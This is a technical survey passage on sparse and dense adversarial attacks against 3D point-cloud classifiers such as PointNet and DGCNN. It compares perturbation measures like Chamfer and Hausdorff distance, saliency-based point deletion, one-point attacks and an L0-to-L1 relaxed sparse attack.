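# Sparsity and perturbation budgets in adversarial attacks on 3D point clouds

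## Point-cloud classifiers, adversarial changes and how their size is measured

A 3D point cloud is an unordered set of points in space that outlines the surface of an object or scene. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, and software can sample them from a computer-aided design (CAD) model. A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that takes a point cloud, usually 1,024 points for one object, and returns a label such as "chair" or "bottle".

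An adversarial attack alters the input to make the network return a wrong label, ideally without a person noticing the change. A dense attack moves every point slightly, while a sparse attack moves a few points further and leaves the rest unchanged. Which is the smaller change depends on how size is measured, and published work uses several measures that rank attacks differently.

### From points to a label

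Pixels reach an image classifier in a fixed grid. Points have no such order: a computer can list the same 1,024 points in any sequence, and the label must come out the same each time. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved this with a network of the form

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\gamma\left(\max_{i}\,h(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h$ is a small network that turns the three coordinates of one point into 1,024 numbers, called features, using the same weights for every point. The maximum is taken over the points separately for each feature, so if three points have the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 on a feature, the object gets 0.9. The result is one list of 1,024 features for the whole object, however many points it has. Point clouds also tend to have 1,024 points, but this is a coincidence. A classifier $\gamma$ then converts the list into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label.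 Because the maximum does not depend on the order of the points, reordering them does not change the label.

Two auxiliary networks also estimate matrices that bring the points, and later their features, into a standard alignment. They raised accuracy on ModelNet40, the usual benchmark, from 87.1% to 89.2%. The maximum matters more, since replacing it with an average lowered the basic network's accuracy from 87.1% to 83.8%. An ordinary network that received the points as a sorted list reached only 45.0%. Because the network takes a maximum, many points may contribute nothing to the final list. The points that supply at least one entry in that list are called critical points.

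PointNet processes each point on its own, and its successors added information about neighbouring points. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies small PointNets to overlapping local regions, then to groups of those regions, and so on up to the whole object. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which computes features for the links between each point and its nearest neighbours, and at every layer finds the neighbours again by comparing the points' current features. Point transformers use self-attention, a weighted sum whose weights depend on how the points relate to one another. *Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) restricts self-attention to each point's 16 nearest neighbours, while *PCT* (2020) applies it across the entire cloud.

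The difference matters to an attacker because moving one point in PointNet changes that point's features and, at most, the alignment matrices, while in the later networks it also changes the features of nearby points.

### The test objects

ModelNet40 has 12,311 CAD models in 40 classes, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. It comes from a larger collection that Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) built for *3D ShapeNets*. They downloaded models from the web, paid crowd workers to throw out those in the wrong category, and then checked each model by hand to remove stray items such as a floor or a person next to the object. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from each surface and scale them to fit a ball of radius 1, so distances in attack papers have no physical unit. A move of 0.5 is half the ball's radius, whether the object is a cup or an aeroplane.

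These models are complete and free of noise, unlike real scans. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham et al., 2019) introduced ScanObjectNN, a dataset of 2,902 objects in 15 classes taken from scanned indoor scenes. The objects have holes, uneven density and, in some versions, pieces of the background. Further versions shift, rotate or rescale the box that cuts the object out of its scene. When trained and tested on the same version, PointNet scored 79.2% on the isolated objects, 73.3% with background and 68.2% on the hardest version. When trained on ModelNet40 and tested on the isolated scanned objects, it scored 42.3%.

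The lower accuracy makes attack results harder to interpret. The attack success rate is the share of attacked objects that the classifier mislabels or, in a targeted attack, assigns the label the attacker chose. If a classifier already mislabels 27% of unmodified objects, many of them will count as successes even though the attack didn't cause the error, unless the experimenters exclude them first.

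### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each class score responds to a small move of each coordinate. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) uses "gray-box" for everything in between. Usage varies. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes its tests as black-box but allows the attacker to know the target network's architecture and train a substitute of the same kind, which would be gray-box under the survey's definitions.

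An attack's success depends heavily on whether the attacker has the network's weights (white-box access). *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) reports that, with this access, moving points or adding scattered single ones fooled a PointNet every time. The clouds with moved points fooled a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, only 5.5% of the time and DGCNN 1.9% of the time, even when any wrong label counted. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, clouds that this attack produced on a substitute network lowered the accuracy of an undefended PointNet from 87.64% to 85.58%. A small change that works under white-box access is therefore much weaker evidence about networks whose weights the attacker has never had than about the network attacked.

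A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output a wrong label chosen in advance, such as "bottle" for a chair. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. This is easier and can usually be done with a smaller change, so the type of attack matters when comparing sizes.

Point clouds also allow more kinds of change than images do. An attacker can add or delete points as well as move them, whereas an image of fixed size cannot gain pixels. Xiang and colleagues moved and added points but ruled out deletion, so that the remaining points would still cover the surface. In the benchmark, Ji and colleagues allowed 100 additions, 200 deletions, or moves within a limit of 0.16, depending on the attack. These three limits may not allow equally large changes.

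### A dense attack as the starting point

Xiang and colleagues set the pattern for much of what followed. Their attack looks for an altered cloud $x'$ that minimises

$$f(x')+\lambda\,D(x,x')$$

where $D$ measures how far $x'$ lies from the original cloud $x$, and $f$ is a misclassification loss. For a target class $t$ and raw class scores $Z$,

$$f(x')=\max\left(0,\ \max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x')\right)$$

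If the target class scores 2.1 and the highest-scoring other class scores 5.0, the loss is 2.9. The loss falls as this gap narrows and is zero once the target class has the highest score, after which the optimiser has only the distance left to reduce. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts relative to the loss. If it is too small, the change becomes conspicuous, and if it is too large, the optimiser keeps the cloud so close to the original that the attack fails. For each attack, Xiang and colleagues searched for a good value in ten steps of bisection and kept the successful cloud with the smallest distance.

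For attacks that move points, they used the L2 norm as $D$, which is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinate changes. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 classes and tried to make the classifier mistake each object for each of the other nine classes. All 2,250 attacks succeeded. The mean L2 norm was 0.3032, ranging from 0.0874 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.4674 for the hardest. If the mean change were spread evenly over 1,024 points, each point would move about 0.0095, less than a hundredth of the ball's radius.

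This objective provides no particular incentive to leave a point exactly where it was. The effect of an L2 penalty on a point weakens as the point nears its original position, so tiny moves add almost nothing to the penalty and tend to remain. In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020) reran the attack in an untargeted version against PointNet and found that it changed 967 of the 1,024 points on average. Their rerun succeeded on 85.9% of objects, compared with 100% in the original experiment, even though its goal was easier. The two runs must therefore differ in more than the goal, but the change is still clearly dense.

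Xiang and colleagues reported how many points they added, but they did not minimise that number, because a count does not work with gradient-based optimisation. They also did not use the L1 constraint, a standard way to obtain sparse changes in images, because they considered it not well defined on point clouds. Later sparse attacks nevertheless use L1 penalties and penalties on groups of coordinates.

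### Measuring moved points

When an attack only moves points, each altered point $p'_i$ has a known original $p_i$, and the change is a set of displacement vectors $\delta_i=p'_i-p_i$ with Euclidean lengths $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$. Four summaries of these vectors are common, and two simple attacks on a cloud of 1,024 points show how much they can differ. One attack moves a single point by 0.5, and the other moves every point by 1/64 (0.015625).

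| Measure | Formula | One point moved by 0.5 | All 1,024 moved by 0.015625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 count of points | $\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\}$ | 1 | 1,024 |
| Sum of lengths | $\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ | 0.5 | 16 |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest displacement | $\max_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ | 0.5 | 0.0156 |

The two attacks have the same L2 norm, but the dense attack's displacements have a total length 32 times larger, and the sparse attack's largest displacement is 32 times longer.

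The factor of 32 is the worst case, the square root of 1,024. If an attack changes $K$ points and has L2 norm $B$, its summed length lies between $B$ and $\sqrt{K}\,B$, and its largest displacement lies between $B/\sqrt{K}$ and $B$. The sum is greatest and the largest displacement is smallest when all $K$ points move the same distance. If only one point moves, both equal $B$. An L2 norm reported without the number of changed points is therefore consistent with very different attacks. The mean of 0.3032 in Xiang and colleagues' experiment could describe a thousand points that each move less than 0.01 or one point that moves almost a third of the radius.

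Papers call the number of changed points the "L0 norm", but strictly the L0 norm is the number of non-zero entries in a vector, and a displacement has three entries per point. Moving a point can change one, two or all three of its coordinates, so 40 changed coordinates may belong to anything from 14 to 40 points. Naderi and Bajić define the L0 norm as the number of non-zero elements of the perturbation but interpret it as the number of changed points. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each point one yes-or-no variable and counting the points marked yes.

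The count of changed points also depends on how far a point must move to count as changed. Under the strict definition, a point that moves by a millionth counts as much as one that crosses the object. For added points, Xiang and colleagues counted only those that ended up more than 0.01 from the original cloud. If the same threshold were applied to moved points, a dense attack that shifts all 1,024 points by 0.0095 would have a count of zero.

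The L∞ norm usually means the largest change in any single coordinate, so a point that moves by 0.16 along all three axes has an L∞ norm of 0.16 but travels 0.277. Ji and colleagues gave every point-moving attack in their benchmark an L∞ limit of 0.16. How tight that limit is depends on how many points an attack may move. Even if each point moves along only one axis, moving all 1,024 by 0.16 produces an L2 norm of 5.12, about seventeen times the mean that Xiang and colleagues needed for targeted attacks on PointNet.

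### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

Once an attack adds or deletes points, the two clouds no longer match up one to one and there are no displacement vectors to sum. Chamfer and Hausdorff distance get around this by pairing each point with the nearest point of the other cloud. For an original cloud $P$ and an altered cloud $P'$, the one-way versions are

$$C(P'\to P)=\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p'\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\lVert p'-p\rVert$$

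$$H(P'\to P)=\max_{p'\in P'}\ \min_{p\in P}\lVert p'-p\rVert$$

Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, and Hausdorff distance is the largest such distance. In a cloud of 1,024 points, one stray point barely changes the Chamfer distance but can determine the Hausdorff distance by itself.

The choice of distance penalty affects how many points an attack adds and how far they stray from the surface. When Xiang and colleagues used a Hausdorff penalty, their attack added 88 points on average and kept them near the surface. With a Chamfer penalty it added 51, with more obvious outliers. Kim and colleagues also observed fewer outliers with Hausdorff distance.

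Neither measure tracks how far individual points move. If a point slides along the surface and stops next to another original point, its gap is small however far it has travelled, so both distances can understate the move. Copies of existing points add nothing to either distance. Kim and colleagues start their point-adding attack from such copies because the copies leave the distance at zero and PointNet's output unchanged.

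The formulas above measure distance from the altered cloud to the original. If an attack only deletes points, every remaining point still coincides with an original one, so both distances are zero even if the attack deletes 500 points. In the opposite direction, from the original to the altered cloud, both distances are zero if an attack only adds points. A measure that covers both kinds of change must combine the two directions, as the standard Hausdorff distance does by taking the larger value.

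### One name, several formulas

Papers use "Chamfer distance" for several different quantities. *A Near-Linear Time Algorithm for the Chamfer Distance* (2023) defines it as a one-way sum of unsquared distances and notes that some papers square each term. In the attack literature, Xiang and colleagues average squared distances in one direction and call the result a "measurement" because it violates the triangle inequality, which a true distance must satisfy. Kim and colleagues average unsquared distances in each direction and keep the larger average. *PWAVEP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences, averages squared distances in each direction and adds the two averages. Naderi and Bajić sum squared distances in both directions and treat averaging as optional.

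The two attacks from the earlier table show how much this matters. We assume that the object is a sphere of radius 1, every moved point travels straight outwards, and the single point moved in the sparse attack has a neighbour 0.1 from its original position. This distance is realistic because 1,024 points spread evenly over such a sphere are roughly 0.1 apart.

| "Chamfer distance" | Definition in | One point moved by 0.5 | All 1,024 moved by 0.015625 |
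|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of squares, altered to original | Xiang and colleagues; Ji and colleagues | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| Sum of both means of squares | Li and colleagues | 0.00025 | 0.00049 |
| Larger of the two plain means | Kim and colleagues | 0.00049 | 0.0156 |
| Sum of squares, both directions | Naderi and Bajić | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Sum of plain distances, altered to original | *A Near-Linear Time Algorithm for the Chamfer Distance* | 0.5 | 16 |

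The figure for the single moved point ranges from 0.00024 to 0.5, a factor of about two thousand. Most of that range comes from summing distances instead of averaging them, which is easy to correct for. Squaring the distances is a bigger problem because it changes how the attacks compare. The dense attack is 32 times larger than the sparse one with plain distances, but with squared distances the two are equal or differ by a factor of two. Leaving most points unmoved therefore does little or nothing to lower a sparse attack's squared Chamfer distance relative to a dense attack's.

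Hausdorff distance has the same problem. For added points, Xiang and colleagues report 0.0105, a mean of squared distances. Its square root is about 0.10, which is larger than the 0.0546 that Kim and colleagues report for their untargeted rerun of the point-adding attack. Comparing the published figures directly would wrongly suggest that the original attack stayed five times closer to the object.

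Misprinted formulas add to the confusion. Naderi and Bajić describe the Hausdorff distance from altered to original points but print the formula for the other direction. For the single point that moves by 0.5, the printed formula would give the distance from its original position to the nearest remaining neighbour, 0.1 before squaring, and would miss the stray point. Ji and colleagues swap the minimum and maximum in their formula, which would give a non-zero distance between a cloud and itself. Their text describes the usual measure, so the error is probably only in the printed formula, but a reader who implements it as printed will not reproduce their numbers.

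Papers also scale objects differently. Xiang and colleagues fit each object into a unit ball, which has a diameter of 2, whereas Kim and colleagues describe fitting it into a unit cube. If that cube has sides of length 1, the same physical change can measure up to twice as large in the ball, and up to four times as large if the distance is squared. Distances from different papers are safe to compare only after being recomputed with the same formula at the same scale. Comparisons within a single paper's table are more reliable.

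### Why a budget needs two numbers

A budget limits what the attacker may do, and each measure makes a poor limit on its own. A cap of 0.5 on the L2 norm allows both attacks in the first table, although one changes a single point and the other changes them all. A cap on the number of changed points does not restrict where those points may go, so one could end up far outside the object, where a simple check for outliers would find it. A cap on the largest displacement lets the attacker move every point by the full allowed distance.

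A sparse attack therefore needs a point budget, which limits how many points it may change, and a distance budget, which limits how far they may move. If at most $K$ points move by at most $\varepsilon$ each, the summed length of the moves is at most $K\varepsilon$ and their L2 norm is at most $\sqrt{K}\,\varepsilon$. For 40 points and a distance limit of 0.1, these maximums are 4 and about 0.63. If all 1,024 points in a cloud may move by the same distance, they rise to 102.4 and 3.2.

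## Why a few points can decide the prediction

A sparse attack works only if some points affect the classifier's output far more than others. PointNet has this property by design, because its pooling step keeps only the largest value of each feature across the points.

### Critical points

Suppose a cloud has four points and the network computes three features for each of them, where PointNet would compute 1,024.

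| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A, B and C each have the highest value on one feature, so they are the critical points. D is second on every feature, so deleting it leaves the pooled list at (5, 6, 4). The label stays the same because the rest of the network receives only that list. Deleting A changes the list to (4, 6, 4), and D becomes critical because it now has the highest value on the first feature.

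Qi and colleagues proved the general rule. Besides the critical set $\mathcal{C}_S$ of a cloud $S$, they define an upper-bound shape $\mathcal{N}_S$, which contains every position in space whose features nowhere exceed the pooled maxima. Any cloud $T$ with

$$\mathcal{C}_S\subseteq T\subseteq\mathcal{N}_S$$

has the same pooled features as $S$ and therefore the same class scores. In the example, an extra point with features (5, 5, 3) lies inside the upper-bound shape and has no effect. One with features (5, 7, 3) lies outside and raises the second maximum to 7.

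The critical set needs at most one point per feature, or 1,024 points for PointNet. Under this bound, every point in a 1,024-point cloud could be critical, but measured critical sets are smaller. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, counted roughly 450 to 500 critical points in ModelNet clouds of 2,048 points.

The proof covers the basic network, but the full PointNet also contains the two alignment networks, which each pool over the whole cloud. Deleting a point that supplies no maximum in the final pooling step can therefore still change an alignment matrix, and with it the features of every other point. The rule holds exactly only if the points that supply maxima in the alignment networks also stay in place.

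Randomly deleting half the points lowered PointNet's accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points. Qi and colleagues use critical points to explain this robustness to missing data, but the theorem alone cannot explain it, because the deletion also removes about half the critical points. Accuracy probably holds up because a neighbour of a deleted point usually has similar features, much as D nearly replaces A in the table. An attacker can look for points that have no such replacement.

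Deleting a point can only lower a maximum, and no further than the highest value among the remaining points. Moving a point is more powerful because it can also raise a maximum, and PointNet's feature values have no upper limit. If D moved to a position where its features were (9, 3, 3), the pooled list would become (9, 6, 4), even though D was not critical before the move.

### Networks that use neighbourhoods

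In PointNet++ and DGCNN, a feature depends on several points, so the rule does not hold in this form. If a network averaged the features of A with those of its neighbour D, the first feature of A would be 4.5. Deleting D might leave B as A's nearest neighbour, and the value would fall to 4. A point can therefore affect the result through its neighbours without supplying any maximum. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) limits the theory to networks in which a single point determines each pooled feature for this reason.

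Some points still matter more than others in these networks, but an attacker has to estimate their influence in another way. There are about $3\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten points out of 1,024, so testing every set is infeasible. Most methods instead score each point and select those with the highest scores.

### Ranking points by their gradients

The simplest score for a point is the length of the loss gradient with respect to its three coordinates. The attacker ranks the points by this score, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for the whole cloud.

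A gradient describes only the effect of very small moves. In the basic PointNet, D's gradient is exactly zero because raising its first feature from 4 to 4.1 still leaves it below A's 5. The ranking therefore misses D even if a longer move would change the label. Gradients can also be close to zero at important points because of saturation, which occurs when the classifier is so confident that a small change barely affects its output.

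### Saliency maps and deletion attacks

Deletion is also difficult because a point is either present or absent, so there is no gradient for removing it. Zheng and colleagues instead moved points gradually towards the centre of the cloud, where a point carries little information about the object's shape. To test this substitute, they deleted 100 of 1,024 points from one copy of a cloud and moved the same 100 points to the centre in another. PointNet gave both copies the same label in more than 95% of cases.

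Their saliency score for point $i$ is

$$s_i=-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i}\,r_i^{\,1+\alpha}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the correct label and $r_i$ is the point's distance from the centre, which they define by the median of each coordinate. The score is positive if moving the point inwards would increase the loss. They set $\alpha$ to 1, so the distance enters squared. Two points with the same derivative of −0.2, at distances of 0.9 and 0.3, score 0.162 and 0.018. The outer one counts nine times as much.

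The attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the remaining cloud and repeats. (The printed pseudocode swaps the highest and lowest scores; the text is correct.) After 200 deletions, accuracy on ModelNet40 was 44.3% for PointNet, 58.5% for PointNet++ and 64.2% for DGCNN. Deleting the same number of points at random left all three at about 87% or above. For PointNet, Zheng and colleagues also tried deleting the points that supplied the most maxima, again recalculating after each round, which lowered accuracy to 58.1%. The number of maxima doesn't reflect how much the later layers depend on each feature, whereas the gradient does.

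Deleting the points with the lowest scores instead raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%. Calculating the scores requires the correct label, so this isn't a usable defence.

The deleted points tend to form clusters, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues observe that people also see some of the reduced clouds as other objects, so it is debatable whether the classifier is wrong in those cases. Two hundred points are almost a fifth of the cloud, a large budget for a sparse attack.

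Wicker and Kwiatkowska's algorithm computes the critical points, goes through them in some order and deletes each one unless its removal would make the classifier more confident in the correct label. It then recomputes the critical set, since deletions make new points critical. Once the predicted label changes, the algorithm tests the deleted points one at a time and restores each one that can be put back without making the prediction correct again. It can then start again with a different order.

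The test used 200 ModelNet40 objects of 2,048 points each and allowed five seconds per object. When the attack deleted a quarter of the points, PointNet's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 17.9%, and when it deleted half, accuracy fell to 4.1%. Deleting the same numbers of points at random left accuracy at 79.4% and 78.2%. Some objects needed far fewer deletions. Removing 32 points changed the prediction for a person to "plant", and removing 26 changed the prediction for a car to "sofa". The attack was weaker on objects from real laser scans of street scenes, where deleting a quarter of the points lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 49.5%. The abstract also reports an accuracy of 0% after removing at most 6.5% of the input, but that result applies to VoxNet, a network that divides space into small cubes.

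Wicker and Kwiatkowska also prove that their algorithm finds the smallest successful deletion if it tries every order of the critical points. Trying every order is infeasible in practice, since 450 points have more than $10^{1000}$ possible orders.

An attacker who sees the class scores can run the attack without the network's weights, by deleting one point at a time and noting which deletions change the scores. On the street scans, this version was as effective as the white-box version but took about 24 seconds per object instead of 5.

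### Predicting vulnerable points without the target network

If the same parts of an object matter to many classifiers, an attacker might recognise them from geometry alone. Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, where "no-box" means that the attacker has neither the target network's weights nor its outputs.

They describe each point by 14 numbers, including its distance from the centre of the cloud, the number of other points within 0.1, and its distance from the weighted average of its neighbours, which is large at edges and corners. For each of PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, they fit a linear regression that uses these numbers to predict Zheng and colleagues' saliency scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then average the three sets of coefficients. For a new object, the attack calculates the 14 numbers for each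 point, predicts its score with the averaged coefficients, and deletes the points with the highest predicted scores.

The share of ModelNet40 test objects misclassified after 200 deletions was as follows:

| Classifier | Random points | Predicted from geometry | White-box saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.10% | 38.13% | 66.97% |
| PointNet++ | 11.39% | 25.66% | 38.17% |
| DGCNN | 11.33% | 35.11% | 43.47% |
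| PointConv | 11.89% | 30.09% | 35.86% |

PointConv, which applies a form of convolution to point clouds, is the fairest test because the regression never used PointConv's scores. It misclassified 11.53% of the unmodified objects, and Naderi and colleagues count these errors as successful attacks. After subtracting them, deleting the predicted points raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points, and deleting the white-box points raised it by about 24. With 100 deletions, the increases were about 7 and 10 percentage points.

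The regression explains around 94% of the variation in the saliency scores, but Naderi and colleagues fitted it only to the highest-scoring points of each cloud. The overlap between the 200 points it picks and the true top 200 is more informative. More than half of the points match, compared with about a fifth for random picks. Part of this overlap follows from the definition of the saliency score, which has the distance from the centre as a factor, so a feature that measures this distance is bound to help.

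Points chosen by geometry also transferred between networks better than points chosen with one network's gradients. When the attacker deleted 100 points from objects that PointConv then classified, choosing the points by geometry, with coefficients fitted to PointNet, produced an error rate of 20.31%, compared with 15.61% using PointNet's gradients. The vulnerability of some points thus seems to depend more on the object than on the particular classifier. On PointNet itself, however, choosing by geometry produced an error rate nearly 29 percentage points lower than the white-box attack did.

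### Moving a single point

The smallest possible point budget is one. Tan and Kotthaus (2023), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, choose that point with integrated gradients, an attribution method that divides the network's output among its inputs. For coordinate $j$ of a cloud $x$ and a neutral baseline $x'$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

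where $F$ is the score of the predicted class. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual cloud and averages the gradient along the way. This reduces the problem of saturation, because the average includes stages at which the score was still rising.

The attack selects the point with the highest attribution and blocks the gradients of all the others. An optimiser moves the point to lower the score of the original class. If progress stalls, the attack adds random noise to the point's position. The attack stops when the label changes. Tan and Kotthaus drew up to 25 test objects per ModelNet40 class, kept those that the classifier labelled correctly and counted any wrong label as a success. They did not penalise distance.

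| Classifier | Success rate | Mean Hausdorff distance | Altered clouds still within the original coordinate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.7% | 0.845 | 41.2% |
| PointNet++ | 99.1% | 16.1 | 13.3% |
| DGCNN | 90.9% | 1.69 | 13.4% |
| PointMLP | 52.9% | 1.90 | 8.8% |

PointMLP is a later classifier that reached 94.5% accuracy on ModelNet40. The coordinates of an unmodified object run from −1 to 1 on each axis. As only one point moves, it must travel at least the Hausdorff distance. (One of the paper's tables prints 0.864 for PointNet, but the reported average move of 0.488 along each axis matches 0.845.)

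The choice of point matters, though less than the success rates might suggest. The attack still fooled PointNet in 82.5% of cases when it used plain gradients instead of integrated gradients. A targeted version succeeded on only 58.5% of objects when the target was the class with the second-highest score, 20.9% when it was a random class and 6.3% when it was the lowest-scoring class.

The result for PointNet++ depends heavily on the random point where its sampling starts. The network first selects a subset of points with farthest point sampling, which begins at a random point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already picked. With a different random start, only 9.4% of the altered clouds still fooled the network.

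Max pooling helps explain why one point can be enough to change the prediction. A point far from the object can have the highest value on many features at once, and the network then passes on its values instead of those of the other points. Tan and Kotthaus tested this by replacing the maximum in PointNet. With an average, the attack's success rate fell to 44.8%. With the median, it fell to 0.9%, but accuracy on unmodified objects also fell, to 74.5%. In the table of four points, raising the first feature of A from 5 to 50 changes the maximum to 50 and the average from 3.5 to 14.75, while the median stays at 3.5.

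Whether such a move is still a small change depends on the measure. It changes only one point, the fewest possible. Its L2 norm is at least 0.845, almost three times the mean of 0.3032 in Xiang and colleagues' dense attack on PointNet, even though that attack was targeted. The single-point move compares better on summed length, because the dense attack's moves could add up to as much as 9.7. Someone looking at the cloud would see an intact object with one dot well away from it.

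Tan and Kotthaus consider the size acceptable, noting that 0.488 is 24.4% of an axis, equivalent to about 62 grey levels in an image. The comparison is generous because a pixel cannot leave its range of grey levels, while most of the successful moves took the point outside the range of the original coordinates. The point that fools PointNet++ is at a distance of 16.1, or about eight object widths. The attack is good evidence that a single point can decide these classifiers' predictions, but weak evidence that an attacker could change one point unnoticed.

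### Why the highest-ranked points may not form the best set

A point's score measures its effect when all the other points stay unchanged. Suppose the cloud in the first table also contains E, an exact copy of A with features (5, 1, 2), and the label changes only if the first maximum falls to 4 or below. Deleting either A or E alone has no effect because the other still supplies the 5, so both score zero. With a budget of two points, an attack that follows the ranking deletes B and C, which leaves the pooled list at (5, 3, 3) and the label unchanged. Deleting A and E together gives (4, 6, 4), which changes the label.

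Rankings can also select redundant points. If the two highest-ranked points can each raise the first feature to 8, moving both raises that feature no further than moving one. Moving one of them and a lower-ranked point that raises a different feature might have more effect.

Recalculating the scores after every few deletions partly solves the problem. Zheng and colleagues found that more rounds made their attack stronger, because each new set of scores took the previous deletions into account. Even with recalculation, the attack would miss A and E, because neither scores highly enough to be deleted first.

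Tan and Kotthaus also built a version of their attack that moves the highest-ranked point, then the top two, and so on until the label changes. It fooled DGCNN every time with an average of three points, and PointMLP 99.8% of the time with 13. So a simple ranking can work well with few points when there is no limit on how far the points can move.

Kim and colleagues compared point rankings with a method that chooses the points and their moves together. For the rankings, they used the selection rules from the two deletion attacks but moved the selected points instead of deleting them. In their PointNet results, which Tan and Kotthaus reprint, the attack using high-saliency points succeeded on 58.4% of objects and moved 424 points on average. Random points did almost as well, with 55.6% and 413 points. Selecting from the critical set required 50 points but succeeded on 19.0% of objects. The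 joint method succeeded on 89.4% with 36 points, a small part of the critical set.

The gap probably makes rankings in general look weaker than they are. The saliency score estimates the effect of removing a point, but a point whose removal matters little may still be effective when moved outwards. A fairer test would rank points by how much moving each one within the same distance budget could affect the prediction.

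## Choosing the fewest points: from the L0 count to an L1 penalty

The joint method that fooled PointNet by moving an average of 36 points uses a single optimisation to choose which points to move and how to move them. Kim and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2021, and later papers call it MiniPert or MAE. It aims to minimise the number of changed points, which earlier attacks only reported.

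### A yes-or-no variable for every point

Kim and colleagues give each point $p_i$ two unknowns. The selection variable $a_i$ is 1 if the attack moves the point and 0 if it does not, and the vector $e_i$ holds the direction and length of the move. The altered point is

$$p'_i=p_i+a_i\,e_i$$

so a point with $a_i=0$ stays in place whatever $e_i$ is. The attack then looks for the selection $a$ and the moves $e$ that minimise

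$$\lambda_1\lVert a\rVert_0+\lambda_2\,D(P,P')$$

on condition that the classifier gives the altered cloud $P'$ a different label from the original cloud $P$. The first term counts the selected points, and $D$ measures how far the cloud has changed. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the price of each.

Gradient methods cannot easily handle a condition that is either met or not, so a misclassification loss replaces it:

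$$h(P')=\max\Big(0,\ F_c(P')-\max_{j\neq c}F_j(P')\Big)$$

Here $F_j$ is the classifier's output for class $j$, and $c$ is the correct class. This is the untargeted counterpart of Xiang and colleagues' loss, and it reaches zero as soon as the output for any wrong class equals the output for $c$. The full objective is the sum of the count, the distance and this loss. The main experiments use Hausdorff distance for $D$.

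### Why exact search is out of reach

There are about $3\times10^{66}$ ways to choose 36 points out of 1,024. A computer testing a billion sets per second would need around $10^{50}$ years, and each test is itself an optimisation, because the attacker still has to find the best way to move those 36 points.

Kim and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The work they cite for this concerns sparse solutions of linear systems. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved a result closer to classifiers in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They studied networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and asked whether flipping at most $k$ inputs can change the output. This question is NP-complete for multilayer networks with the common ReLU activation, but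 solvable in polynomial time for a perceptron, which has a single layer.

The smallest set of flips is easy to find for the perceptron because each flip changes the score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other inputs. An attacker can rank the inputs by that amount and flip them in order, largest first, until the output changes. In a deeper network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so ranking no longer guarantees the smallest set, as with the duplicate points A and E.

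These worst-case results mean that an attack can't be guaranteed to find the smallest set for every network, so the 36 points are an upper bound on the number needed to fool PointNet. The smallest set may still be easy to find for a particular chair and a particular trained PointNet.

### From a count to a sum

The relaxation lets each $a_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 and replaces the count with a sum:

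$$\min_{a,e}\ \lambda_1\sum_i a_i+\lambda_2\,D(P,P')+h(P'),\qquad 0\le a_i\le 1$$

The sum $\sum_i a_i$ is the L1 norm of $a$ because no entry is negative. It equals the number of moved points when every $a_i$ is 0 or 1. Entries can also take values in between, so a point with $a_i=0.3$ adds 0.3 to the sum, and the optimiser can follow a gradient from "moved" to "not moved".

The attack sets each $a_i$ at random to 0.0001 or 0.9999 and takes 250 gradient steps. If $g_i$ stands for the gradient of the distance and loss terms with respect to the altered point $p'_i$, the gradients for the two unknowns are

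$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}=\lambda_1+e_i\cdot g_i,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}=a_i\,g_i$$

After the last step, the attack rounds every nonzero $a_i$ to 1 and applies $e_i$ to those points, so even a leftover value of 0.0001 counts as a fully selected point.

Kim and colleagues chose the weights $\lambda_1=0.15$ and $\lambda_2=50$ by exhaustive search. With these weights, selecting one more point adds the same penalty as increasing the Hausdorff distance by 0.003. They saw only minor changes for $\lambda_1$ between 0.1 and 0.2 and $\lambda_2$ between 30 and 50.

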